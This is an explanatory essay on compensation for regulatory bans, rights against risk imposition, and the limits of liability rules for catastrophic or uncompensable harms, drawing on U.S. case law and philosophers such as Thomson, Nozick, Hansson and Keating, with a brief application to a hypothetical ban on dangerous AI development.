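In the leading case, *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Kansas did not have to compensate brewers when it banned making beer for drinking. The brewers argued that the state owed them compensation because they had built their breweries when brewing was legal. The court reasoned that owners hold property on the understanding that they will not use it to injure the community, and that Kansas had never promised to leave its laws unchanged. It contrasted the ban with an earlier case in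 which a dam had permanently flooded a man's land. He was entitled to payment because the public was, in effect, using his property, whereas the brewers kept theirs and could use it for anything lawful.

Judge Brewer of the U.S. Circuit Court had taken the opposite view a year earlier in *State v. Walruff* (1886). The case concerned a brewery in Lawrence, Kansas, that its owners had built in the early 1870s with equipment designed for making beer. Brewer thought that natural justice and the Constitution both required the state to pay if it wanted such a business closed for the public good. He pointed to a glucose factory in his own city, a lawful business with hundreds of thousands of dollars invested, whose product some people considered harmful. If a legislature can close any business it declares harmful without compensation, investors depend entirely on its good judgment.

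*Mugler* is easiest to accept when the owner's activity is clearly the source of the danger. *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) concerned red cedars in Virginia that were harmless except that they carried cedar rust, a parasitic disease that damaged nearby apple trees (Fischel 2004). Virginia could order owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. The owners could keep the wood, but the state paid nothing for the value of the standing trees, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law.

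Neither group of owners had done anything wrong, and there would have been no damage if the orchards had been elsewhere. Under rule four, the apple growers could still have had the cedars cut down, but they would have had to pay for them. That would have tested whether the apples were worth more than the trees. The cedar owners have a better case for compensation than the brewery owners, because the only danger they created came from letting trees grow.

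*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) limited the state's power to restrict land use without paying the owner. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and a later law to protect the coast stopped him from building houses on them. The trial court found that this made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that a state which deprives land of all economic value must pay, unless established principles of property and nuisance law already ruled out the use. A legislature cannot avoid paying just by calling the use harmful, since almost any restriction can be described as preventing harm. But the court added that the owner of a nuclear power station would be owed nothing if the state ordered its removal after discovering that it sat on an earthquake fault.

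Courts would naturally start with the same cases if an American legislature banned a dangerous kind of AI development. Under *Mugler*, a company could not demand payment merely because its work had been legal when it invested. *Lucas* would probably help it little, because that case concerned land that had lost all its value, and a data centre can run other software. The company would have a stronger claim if the government took over its computers or models for public use. A legislature could still choose to compensate developers, perhaps to reduce their resistance to a ban. Paying for each abandoned project would give companies a reason to announce more projects, so the legislature would do better to refund only what they had spent before a fixed date.

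## Do people have a right not to be put at risk, or only not to be harmed?

Calabresi and Melamed framed their rules for cases in which one person takes or damages what belongs to another, but a dangerous activity may do neither. Fennell (2007), in *Property and Half-Torts*, points out that a tort has two parts, a risky activity and a harmful outcome, and that scholars who discuss an "entitlement to pollute" rarely separate them. The distinction hardly matters for smoke, because burning cheap coal nearly always dirties the air. But when a risky activity usually causes no harm, the law has to decide whether people are entitled to be free of the risk or only of the injury.

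Suppose a fireworks factory gives each of 1,000 households a one-in-1,000 chance every year of losing a house worth $200,000. On average, one house burns down each year. The law could treat the factory in four ways.

| Rule | What the factory must do | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to exposure | Get every household's agreement | Every household, at a price it accepts |
| Fee for exposure | Pay each household $200 a year | Every household, whether or not its house burns |
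| Damages for harm | Pay $200,000 for each house that burns | Only households that lose their house |
| Ban | Close | Nobody |

The fee and the damages both cost the factory $200,000 a year on average, but the money goes to different people.

### Stoves, cars and a sleeping neighbour

If people had a right to refuse every risk, ordinary life would stop, because even lighting a gas stove or driving to work slightly endangers the neighbours. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observed that one resident could then forbid another to drive in town, and the driver could forbid the first resident to heat her house with coal. He called the result a "society of stalemates". Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls it the "Paralysis Problem".

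But a right only against harm seems to protect people too little. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. He has not injured her, so if her only right is not to be harmed, he has not violated it. Tort law usually gives her no remedy either. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, cite a series of scholars who treat harm as a general requirement of tort liability. The state can prosecute the man, but it can do that whether or not she had a right against him.

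One compromise is a right only against risks above some threshold. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick doubted that the natural-rights tradition could set such a threshold, because it holds that stealing even a penny violates a right. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying a $100,000 house is an expected loss of ten cents, which is more than a penny. Hansson replied that a theory need not treat a small chance of a large harm like a small harm, but he agreed that the traditional theory of rights does not specify where the threshold should be.

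### Why not allow everything for a fee?

Natural rights theories in the tradition of John Locke treat a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that these theories, which people associate with laissez-faire because they make private property almost sacred, look quite different when applied to pollution. Soot that lands on a neighbour's washing crosses his boundary just as a trespasser does, so a strict reading would severely restrict industry. According to McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, Railton also thought such theories might be unable to explain the morality of risk.

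Nozick's treatment of pollution gives some support to Railton's doubts. Nozick began with Lockean rights but thought forbidding all pollution would exclude too much. He would allow pollution if those who benefit compensate those who suffer. For example, an airport might soundproof the houses around it and pay the owners for any remaining loss in value, but the owners could not veto the noise.

If an airport may make noise and compensate its neighbors, it is not obvious why a man may not break people's arms and compensate them. One of Nozick's reasons against allowing this was that full compensation divides the gains unfairly, because the injurer keeps all of them, as Atlantic did in *Boomer*. A court could try to award the price the injurer and victim would have agreed on, but the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

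Nozick's other main reason was fear. A man who hears that someone broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. If a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he will spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger compensates his victims for their fear, nobody compensates the people who were afraid but escaped. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that people would fear even if they were certain of full compensation. He thought taking a car was different, because few people would fear that someone might borrow their car and pay for it.

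This argument can apply to the sleeping neighbour even though she felt no fear. If the law let people play Russian roulette on sleeping people for a fee, everyone who knew the law would have a reason to fear going to sleep.

But people's fear does not closely match the danger they face. Nozick recognised that a single small risk may frighten nobody, while many such risks together frighten everyone without any one person being responsible for the fear. He also conceded that people who grew up among random attacks might get used to them, in which case fear would not be a deep reason for banning them. A rule based on fear also gives little protection against a new hazard that the public has never heard of.

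### A wrong that violates nobody's right

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson accepted that Russian roulette is wrong but denied that it violates a right of the person who survives it. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she argued that people have a claim not to be harmed, but no general claim against risk. In one of her examples, a man clearing his land throws a log into the road, and a walker notices it in time to avoid it. If everyone had a right against risk, the man might have violated even the right of someone in Hong Kong, who could have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log.

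Thomson was not satisfied with restricting the right to high risks. The walker might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, each with a different probability, so there was no single risk to call high or low. She thought that throwing the log was wrong mainly because the law forbids it, and that the law does so partly because the road would become much more dangerous if everyone dumped debris there. Roulette is wrong because it imposes a high risk of death and nothing in the circumstances justifies it.

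This avoids paralysis, but it leaves the sleeper without a complaint of her own. If she has no entitlement against the risk, it is hard to see why the man would need her consent or owe her a fee. The state could still ban what he did, but then any exceptions would be up to the state rather than her. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, notes that she could permissibly use even extreme force to stop such a man. Thomson could answer that the force protects her right not to be harmed, but there is no harm to prevent when the chamber is empty.

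Thomson's earlier essay *Imposing Risks* (1985) raises the opposite problem, in which a seemingly harmless act kills someone. She imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. According to Zimmerman's *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Thomson held that she ought not to have caused the death but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Zimmerman argues that these claims cannot both be true. He accepts that turning on the stove was permissible and rejects the claim that she ought not to have caused the death.

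Their disagreement affects anyone who must decide before the outcome is known. Hansson imagines an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If only the outcome counted, she would have acted rightly whenever the bridge happened to hold. According to a Jotwell review of his book, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek avoids this by judging a risk on the evidence a reasonable person would have had after investigating carefully. This seems the better standard for a dam, since its operator can inspect the wall but cannot know whether it will fail.

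### A right that gives way

McCarthy defended the right against risk that Thomson rejected, using Thomson's own view that rights are not absolute. Suppose a man will die without a drug, and his neighbour, who is away on holiday, has plenty of it and doesn't need it. He may take some, but he still infringes her right, which explains why he must compensate her afterwards.

McCarthy argued that everyone has a right not to have any risk imposed on them, but that others may infringe this right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden, measured as the harm multiplied by its probability. The pleasure of a drive is enough to justify the tiny risk it creates. Speeding needs a better reason, such as a critically injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

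The right not to be put at risk therefore works like a property rule against radiation and more like a liability rule against careful driving. For risks between these two, McCarthy thought that people should ask for consent if asking is not too burdensome, but need not always get it. The operator of a dam above three farmhouses, for example, would have to ask the families, but could go ahead after they refused if the benefits were large enough. McCarthy left it to intuition how large the benefits must be, so two people who accept his theory could still disagree about whether a given dam is permissible.

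In a harder case, a Sunday driver imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on a man called Jones, and someone else gets the same pleasure from shooting at Jones with a gun that has a million chambers and one bullet. The benefit and the risk are the same, yet many people would permit only the drive. McCarthy suggested that intentions may explain the difference. The driver would enjoy the trip just as much if it endangered nobody, whereas the danger is part of what the shooter enjoys.

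Smith looks for the difference in the risk itself, by separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a careful driver swerves off the road, we expect an explanation, such as a burst tyre. If the gun fires its one bullet, nothing unusual has happened, because every chamber was equally likely to come up. This distinction would rule out firing the gun without ruling out the drive. It works less well for large industrial hazards, since almost any disaster at a well-run plant would have an abnormal cause.

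### Is the danger itself a harm?

If being in danger is already a harm, people don't need a separate right against risk. *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) argues that it is a harm. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021) distinguishes versions of this view based on frustrated preferences, such as Finkelstein's, from versions based on a loss of autonomy.

The argument from preferences starts from the fact that most people would rather have a bruise than a small chance of death. Thomson accepted this but denied that it makes the chance of death a harm. It is hard to find anything in the sleeper's life that has gone worse the next morning.

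Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, based his version on autonomy and compared imposing a risk to laying a trap. If someone hides traps on half the paths through a wood, a walker who happens to take a safe path is unhurt, but she has fewer safe paths to choose from. A trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who never leaves the city. Oberdiek therefore accepted that some risks do no harm of this kind, which helps him avoid ruling out nearly all ordinary activity.

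His account works well for people who live below a dam and can no longer safely spend the night at home. It works less well for roulette, because the sleeper loses a safe option for a second or so and never notices, which seems too slight a loss to explain so serious a wrong.

In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, Rowe rejects the view that risk is a harm, but allows that someone who endangers another person may still wrong them, perhaps by violating their rights or by failing to treat them as someone who is owed a justification. This probably best describes what happens to the sleeper. It also suggests that damages are the wrong remedy, because she has no loss for a court to measure. An order forbidding the man to do it again would protect her better.

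### Sharing risks fairly

Hansson began with a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk and asked what could override it. In his view, larger benefits for other people are not enough. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory, and the only competent repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if he went in. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman in means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten, but Hansson thought a rational person might still refuse to impose so great a risk on one man.

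A rule allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed would also fail, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive. But she may gain from a system in which everyone can drive, and Hansson extended this idea to exchanges of different risks. One town can put up with a factory whose products it doesn't use, while another town puts up with a factory that supplies the first. Since a system could benefit everyone and still put nearly all the danger on a lower class, he added that it must be equitable. On his view, a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

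This permits driving but forbids playing Russian roulette on sleeping people, since no sleeper benefits from a general freedom to do so. It also raises the useful question of whether the people living below a dam get a fair share of what it produces. But they have no individual veto, and somebody must decide what counts as fair.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried had proposed a similar exchange, in which everyone gains the freedom to impose normal risks on others. Nozick pointed out that a child who dies from one of these risks never gets to use that freedom, and the fact that every adult once faced the same danger doesn't help the child.

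### Paying before or after

In the fireworks example, suppose one house burns down this year. If the factory pays fees, all 1,000 families receive $200, including the one that lost a $200,000 house. If it pays damages, that family recovers the value of its house, and the other 999 get nothing for the danger, even if they lay awake worrying about it.

People can partly turn one system into the other. The 1,000 households could pool their fees and have $200,000, enough to replace one house. But if the fires are independent, there is about a 26% chance that two or more houses burn in a year, so the pool would often run short. An insurer with customers in many towns could cover the bad years.

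McCarthy argued that a promise to pay for any harm fully compensates a person for a risk, since she will be no worse off whatever happens. For most risks, he preferred this to paying people a fee for being exposed, because it requires far fewer payments. With a one-in-10,000 risk, fees are due 10,000 times as often as damages. Paying damages also doesn't require tracing everyone exposed or knowing how likely the harm was. If a regulator estimated the chance of a fire at one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, each household's fee would be $20 instead of $200, but damages for a burnt house would not change.

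This reasoning also helps explain why courts compensate only people who have suffered harm. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory against critics who thought it could not fit negligence law. But they also consider a risk of incurable cancer, where compensation paid only after the illness develops would be inadequate.

When someone dies, compensation for the death can only go to somebody else. Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to that compensation while they were alive. If an estate would receive $10 million and the chance of death is one in a million, a company might pay up to $10 for the right. Everyone exposed to the risk could then have a little money to spend, but the person who dies would have received at most $10 for her life. A young child could not make the sale.

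### One expected death, two kinds of danger

Suppose a factory gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. The expected number of deaths is one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. If the risks are perfectly linked, either everyone survives or everyone dies.

| | Independent risks | Linked risks |
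|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | About 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance that exactly one person dies | About 37% | None |
| Chance that all die | Practically none | One in a million |

McCarthy considered a man who could pour a chemical into a river and expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. He thought their rights might add up to a strong reason against doing so, even though each risk is tiny. But he measured each person's burden by her own chance of harm, so the total burden is the same whether or not the risks are linked. Oberdiek's account has the same limitation if it counts only the safe options that each person loses.

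Fairness could even favour the linked risk, because either everyone is harmed or no one is. Independent risks may leave one family in mourning while its neighbours enjoy the factory's products.

The two can cause different amounts of fear, but perhaps the wrong one causes more. Independent risks would kill someone in most years, and the deaths would be in the news. The linked risk would have a 99.9% chance of causing no accident in 1,000 years, so people might stop thinking about it.

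Requiring consent works better, provided that people know the risks are linked. A woman might accept a tiny chance of her own death but refuse the same chance of dying together with her children and everyone else in her city, and she would not have to prove to a court how much worse that is.

Hansson gives a reason to treat the linked risk separately even without asking her. Expected deaths are a good guide to traffic rules because there are so many accidents that chance evens out. If one rule leads to 300 expected deaths a year and another to 400, choosing the first will almost certainly save lives. A nuclear war or an ecological collapse is too large for any number of other decisions to even out. This is why an average is not enough, but it does not settle how much more protection people should have against the linked risk.

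Damages make linked risks cheaper for the factory's owner than independent ones. Suppose the owner has $1 billion and owes $10 million for each death. With independent risks, he can almost certainly pay every claim and should expect to pay about $10 million a year. With linked risks, he has a one-in-a-million chance of owing $10 trillion, but he can lose only his $1 billion, so his expected payment is $1,000.

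## What happens to a liability rule when the harm cannot be compensated?

A liability rule lets one person harm another on condition that he pays for the harm. After a deadly disaster, the payment can fail in four ways. The victim may be dead, so someone else gets the money. The loss may be one that no amount of money can make up for. The injurer may have too little money to pay. Or the disaster may leave nobody to sue, judge or collect. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

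### The money goes to someone else

In medieval England, a claim for a wrongful injury died with the victim. Legislatures have since replaced that rule with two kinds of claim, as Keating explains in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*. The victim's estate can recover what the victim could have claimed if he had lived, such as damages for pain before he died. Close relatives can claim for their own losses. Under the first statute of this kind, which Parliament passed in 1846, they could recover only the financial benefits they would probably have received from him. Many American states now also compensate them for losing the relationship. But in most states, neither claim covers what the victim's life was worth to the victim.

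Keating thinks this is consistent with the purpose of damages, because no payment can restore a dead person to his former position. But the injurer then pays nothing for the largest part of the loss, which "can be taken for free" (Keating 2003, *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*). Lawyers have an old saying that it is cheaper to kill a victim than to maim him. Between 1984 and 1993, New York City juries awarded an average of over $1 million for wrongful deaths and over $3 million in the injury cases Keating compares them with. Part of the gap presumably reflects the cost of caring for survivors, which is a real loss. But the gap still gives injurers less reason to prevent deaths than to prevent severe injuries.

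Suppose a factory gives each of its 1,000 neighbours a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year, and each would pay $10 to remove that risk. An alarm that would remove it costs $3,000 and is worth $10,000 to the neighbours in total. But the chance that one of them dies is about one in 1,000, so if relatives recover $1 million for a death, the factory expects to pay only $1,000 in damages. It therefore has no financial reason to buy the alarm, even though it could pay any damages in full.

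### No sum makes good the loss

Damages work best for things that people can replace. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, calls a thing replaceable if its owner believes the market offers an equivalent. Someone whose car is wrecked can use damages equal to its market price to buy another just like it, and is then no worse off. If the car was an heirloom, the market price is too low, but its owner might still have accepted some larger sum.

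With a death or a severe injury, there may be no sum that the victim or the family would have accepted in exchange. A West Virginia court accepted in 1986 that a family would not have traded their son's life for $10 million, but added that they would not have traded it for $1 billion either. The dispute over the Kinley farm was different because the family's expert could at least name a price, even if the judge did not believe it. When a child dies, a more careful appraisal will not help a court find the price the parents would have accepted, because there is no such price.

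Courts award money even when the harm cannot be compensated. Keating says that such awards partly mark how serious the harm was. That is a good reason to award them, but the award is still not an estimate of what the victim would have charged. If a court sets damages for a cracked wall too low, the owner loses the shortfall, whereas a person who would not have sold at all loses the power to refuse and gets nothing that replaces it. Kaplow and Shavell's case for setting damages at the average harm has the same problem, because people who would not have sold have no price for a court to average.

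### The injurer runs out of money

Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if he cannot pay all the damages he owes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a person has too little reason to avoid harm. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether he owes $30,000 or $100,000, so he treats the two accidents alike.

In a related model, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, added the possibility that victims do not sue. An injurer's expected payment is then

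*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *p* is the probability of an accident, *q* is the probability that victims sue, *h* is the harm, and *y* is the injurer's assets. The last term is whichever of *h* and *y* is smaller. Society's expected loss is *p* × *h*. The two are equal only if victims are certain to sue and the injurer can pay for the whole harm.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm can lose no more than it has, so it expects to pay only one thousandth of $100 billion, or $100 million. A precaution that costs $500 million would remove the risk, and society would gain twice that amount. The firm would save only $100 million, so it refuses to take the precaution.

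The firm may also undertake a project that does more harm than good. If the project earns $300 million, the firm gains $200 million on average after allowing for the damages it might pay, while society loses $700 million. Shavell distinguished the mistake of running a plant too carelessly from the mistake of building it at all.

Judgment-proof injurers are often poor individuals or small firms, but a large firm can also be judgment-proof if it causes more harm than it can pay for. Shavell listed mass food poisoning, drugs with harmful side effects, oil spills and radioactive releases as accidents that could exhaust the assets of even large enterprises. He also imagined an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

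A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if he was careless, reduces the problem. Suppose the firm could halve its risk for $80 million. If it must pay for any harm it causes, it will not buy the precaution, because its expected payment would fall by only $50 million, from $100 million to $50 million. If taking the precaution frees it from liability altogether, the firm will buy it, because it would save the full $100 million. But the firm still would not spend $500 million on precautions, because its expected payment for being careless is at most $100 million.

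### Nobody is left to collect

Some disasters could destroy the courts, the government that enforces their judgments and the people who might sue. In Shavell's formula, *q* is then zero, so the expected payment is zero however rich the injurer is. His result that injurers take no care if nobody can sue them applies here too, although he was thinking of harm that is hard to trace or spread over many people.

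Suppose the same firm can choose between two designs for a plant. The first carries a one-in-1,000 risk of $1 trillion of harm that the courts would survive, and the second carries the same risk of a disaster that ends the legal system. The firm expects to pay $100 million in damages under the first design and nothing under the second. If the second is even slightly cheaper to build, the firm has a reason under a liability rule to choose the more destructive plant.

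The firm's owners would probably choose the first design anyway, because the other disaster could kill them too. But that motive has nothing to do with liability, and it reflects only what they and their families would lose. That is a tiny part of the harm, while the owners could keep all of the profit.

### Could the injurer pay someone else?

Liability deters harm by making the injurer pay, whether or not the victim receives the money. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that injurers and victims would both behave optimally if injurers paid the state for the harm and victims bore their own losses. This is the best reason to think that financial incentives can work even when the harm cannot be compensated.

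A fine can still deter the factory even when the victim cannot be compensated. The factory's neighbours would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody dies, which amounts to $10 million for each death prevented. If the state fined the factory $10 million for a death, the expected fine would be $10,000, so the factory would buy the $3,000 alarm. The lack of a price at which anyone would agree to die also matters less, because the fine only has to reflect what people would pay to avoid a small risk.

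On this reply, a liability rule loses something that made it look like protection for the individual. On Coleman and Kraus's account, a person whose right rests on a liability rule has had it fully respected once she receives the money. The threat of a fine, payable to the state after her death, may make her death less likely, as a speed limit does, but the fine does not compensate her and so cannot respect her right in this way.

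Fines also depend on the injurer's ability to pay, so they do not solve the third failure. One alternative is to charge the firm in advance for the expected harm, because it can easily pay $1 billion beforehand but cannot pay $1 trillion after a disaster. If the state waives the charge when the firm installs the $500 million precaution, the firm will install it.

Such a charge works only if officials estimate the risk accurately. If they put it at one in 10,000, they will charge $100 million, and the firm will again refuse the precaution. Like a fee for exposure, the charge requires officials to know the odds beforehand, and they must also know how each precaution changes those odds. Damages do not require this knowledge. *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* suggests that this difference helps to explain why governments rarely use such taxes except against pollution. Pollution also suits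 such taxes because officials can often measure emissions, but they cannot measure the odds of an unprecedented disaster.

The state could instead require a bond, a sum that the firm deposits and forfeits if it does harm. This stops owners from withdrawing the firm's assets before victims can sue, but it doesn't make the firm richer, so a firm worth $100 billion cannot post a bond for $1 trillion. Insisting on the full amount would close the firm even if it had taken every worthwhile precaution. Shavell made a similar objection to requiring minimum assets. In his example, a chemical plant could cause losses of up to several million dollars, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule that only owners with $2 million may run such a plant excludes some people who would gladly have paid the $100,000.

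Compulsory insurance avoids that difficulty because the owner pays a premium based on the expected loss. Few judgment-proof owners would buy enough insurance voluntarily. An owner with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of his premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. If he must insure, the premium makes him consider the whole expected harm before he starts the activity.

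The effect of insurance on care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can check whether a plant has a safety valve can lower the premium for plants that do, but it may be unable to tell how well a utility trains its operators. Shavell gave the example of a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance. The utility may neglect training and inspections because the insurer will pay, whereas without insurance its own $200 million would be at stake. The insurer must also be able to pay. If a disaster would bankrupt it, victims will bear the losses it can't cover, and the premium it needs to charge will be too low.

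For the firm with a one-in-1,000 risk, these methods produce the following expected costs if it takes no precautions.

| Method | If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm | If the disaster would end the legal system |
|---|---|---|
| Damages or a fine afterwards | $100 million | Nothing |
| The largest bond the firm could post | $100 million | Nothing extra, since it would lose everything anyway |
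| Full insurance at a fair premium | $1 billion, if an insurer could pay the claim | Nothing, since no one could claim |
| A charge in advance | $1 billion, if officials know the risk | Whatever officials decide to charge |

Only the charge in advance still works for the case in the last column, because it doesn't depend on anything that happens after the disaster. But it has little in common with a liability rule, because officials must judge the danger before anyone is hurt. If they can do that, they can also order the precaution.

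Shavell discussed two further remedies, though neither works if the harm leaves no court to impose it. Courts can make a parent company or shareholders liable too. If the firm had a parent with another $500 billion, the expected payment would rise to $600 million, which would give the two companies a reason to pay for the $500 million precaution. The state can also imprison people who have no money left to pay. But prison is costly, and as Keating points out, criminal penalties are mainly for serious wrongdoing, whereas a moment of ordinary inattention can kill someone.

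### When should the state regulate instead?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that bear on whether to control a danger by liability or by safety rules:

- whether private parties or officials know more about the danger
- whether injurers could pay for all the harm
- whether they might escape being sued
- what each system costs to run.

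Liability has an advantage when firms know more than officials, because firms can use that knowledge to decide which precautions are worth buying. It also saves money when accidents are rare, since courts are needed only after an accident. Safety rules have an advantage when firms couldn't pay damages or might never be sued, because firms must obey the rules whatever they expect to owe later.

Suppose a valve costs $5 million and prevents an accident that otherwise has a one-in-ten chance of happening. The accident would do $20 million of harm at half of a country's chemical plants and $200 million at the rest, and only the owners know which plants are which. Ideally, the more dangerous plants would fit the valve and the others would not. Liability achieves this if every owner can pay for the harm, because the valve saves $20 million in expected damages at a more dangerous plant but only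 $2 million at a safer one.

A regulator who cannot tell the plants apart should require the valve everywhere, because the average expected harm is $11 million. This wastes $3 million at each safer plant. Suppose, however, that each owner has only $30 million. The owners of dangerous plants then expect to pay just $3 million, so under liability nobody fits the valve. The regulator's crude rule is much better than liability in this case, because it avoids $20 million of expected harm at each dangerous plant for $5 million.

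Shavell's model also covers using regulation and liability together. If the fear of lawsuits still influences firms, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because that fear will make the most dangerous firms do more than the standard requires. When firms can pay too little of the harm or are too unlikely to be sued, as in the extreme case of a disaster that ends the legal system, none of them goes beyond the standard. Adding liability then achieves nothing, and the regulator has to set the standard as if there were no courts.

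*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* favours lawsuits for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing regulations is slow and expensive. This is sensible for the many unlikely ways a toaster might hurt someone. But if a firm could do $1 trillion of harm, the cost of writing a rule is small compared with what society loses when the firm refuses to take the precaution. The paper also recommends regulation where companies are too poor to pay for the injuries they cause.

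Regulation also leaves a gap because, as Shavell observed, a firm that obeys the rules doesn't have to bear the expected harm that remains. If a required precaution only halved the trillion-dollar risk, $500 million of expected harm would be left, and the firm would expect to pay $50 million of it. The firm could then profit from a project that earns $200 million, even though the project should not go ahead because its expected harm is greater than its earnings. To prevent this, officials would have to charge the firm for the remaining risk or decide whether to permit the project at all.

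### How much precaution is enough?

So far, the aim has been to make firms take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, argued that this is enough only when money can repair the harm. A factory that spoils its neighbours' paintwork can take the cheapest course and share the savings with them afterwards, but it cannot do this for neighbours it has killed. The terms must therefore be fair when the factory imposes the risk.

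Keating thinks fair terms rule out trading a person's life for trivial benefits to others, however many people benefit. In an example he adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a piece of transmitting equipment has fallen on a technician during a broadcast of the television series *Baywatch* to a billion viewers. Saving the technician's life means interrupting the programme for 30 minutes. If each viewer would pay a cent to avoid the interruption, avoiding it is worth $10 million to them in total, but this does not seem to be a reason to let him die. Keating thinks the number of people affected matters only when the losses are comparable, as when some people face death and others face quadriplegia.

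He found this idea in two standards that American law uses. The "safe level" standard requires eliminating every significant risk of physical harm, whatever it costs. The "feasible" standard requires eliminating every significant risk, up to the point where going further would cripple the activity.

Suppose a cotton mill makes a profit of $50 million a year. It can take three precautions against dust, each of which would prevent one death a year from lung disease, at annual costs of $5 million, $20 million and $200 million. A cost-benefit analyst who values each life saved at $10 million would require only the first. The feasible standard would require the first two, since the mill could still make $25 million a year. Under the safe-level standard, the mill would have to close if the risk left after the first two precautions was significant.

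Keating explained the choice between the two standards by what society would give up. American law has applied the safe-level standard to pesticides on food, and a country with plenty of food loses little if its farms produce slightly less. The law has applied the feasible standard to cotton dust in mills, because losing whole industries would seriously damage people's lives. He admitted that the feasible standard assumes that an industry which survives in the market is worth having. Yet diamond mining flourished in South Africa under apartheid because black workers had no better choice than to accept its dangers.

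Defenders of cost-benefit analysis answer that people put a price on small risks of death every day. As articles from the Cato Institute point out, people buy cheaper ladders and smaller cars instead of the safest ones available, and the economic approach to regulation therefore tries to balance risk against cost, not eliminate risk. The $20 million that the mill spends to save one life might save ten if a hospital spent it. On this view, the *Baywatch* example is misleading because it concerns one known man who will certainly die, whereas safety rules usually reduce small risks to people nobody can identify in advance.

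Keating replied that a person who accepts a risk for her own purposes has not agreed to bear it for other people's. He added that when an activity is large enough, some deaths are certain, and only how many and whose are unknown. But even on Keating's view, that certainty does not by itself make it unfair to impose a risk. Driving also kills people every year, and he thought drivers could fairly impose that risk on one another because each of them gains more from the freedom to drive than they lose in safety.

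It matters more whether the people in danger are also the ones who save the money. If everyone in a country faces the same tiny risk from cheaper cars and enjoys the lower price, they may all reasonably prefer the saving, and a stricter standard would make them buy safety they do not want. If mill workers get lung disease so that other people can have slightly cheaper shirts, the buyers' savings, however large in total, give the workers no reason to accept the disease. Keating's argument is much stronger in the second case.

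Even the price people put on small risks would justify great expense to prevent a large enough catastrophe. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected cost of $80 billion, excluding people not yet born. Someone who rejects Keating's argument completely should therefore support spending up to $80 billion to remove that risk, but liability would give the injurer no reason to spend anything.

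### Who should decide in advance?

Both sides of that dispute thus have reason to control such dangers before anyone is hurt. Doing so doesn't require letting each person in danger forbid the activity, because a legislature or a safety agency can also act in advance without everyone's agreement.

Keating's own theory does not support individual vetoes. He exempted insignificant risks, even of death, because a right against every risk would cause paralysis. For significant risks, he asked whether an activity is to the long-run advantage of the people it endangers most, and whether anyone could reduce the danger without placing a greater burden on a comparable group. A person could still refuse a risk that passes this test, perhaps because she dislikes the company or hopes to be paid, but Keating's argument would not entitle her to stop it.

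A veto can also cause deaths. Suppose a dam would protect 10,000 people from floods but endanger a village just below it. If one villager could block the dam, people it would have saved might drown, and no payment could compensate them either. The villagers have a strong claim to a safer design or to new homes elsewhere. But since people may die whether or not the dam is built, someone has to compare the two dangers, and the fact that death cannot be compensated does not show that a single villager should do it.

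## When will a court stop an activity before it has done harm?

A villager who lives below a dangerous dam can ask a court to stop its operation without waiting for an agency to act. Her right to refuse the danger protects her only if a judge enforces it before the dam breaks, so the judge has to act on a prediction. The judge may deprive other people of a useful dam by issuing an unnecessary order, or people may die because the judge wrongly refused to issue one.

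American courts use two kinds of injunction. A preliminary injunction stops an activity while a lawsuit is under way. A judge may hear the request within days, whereas a full trial can take years. A permanent injunction is a final remedy for someone who has won the case. For each kind, federal courts apply a four-part test set out by the U.S. Supreme Court.

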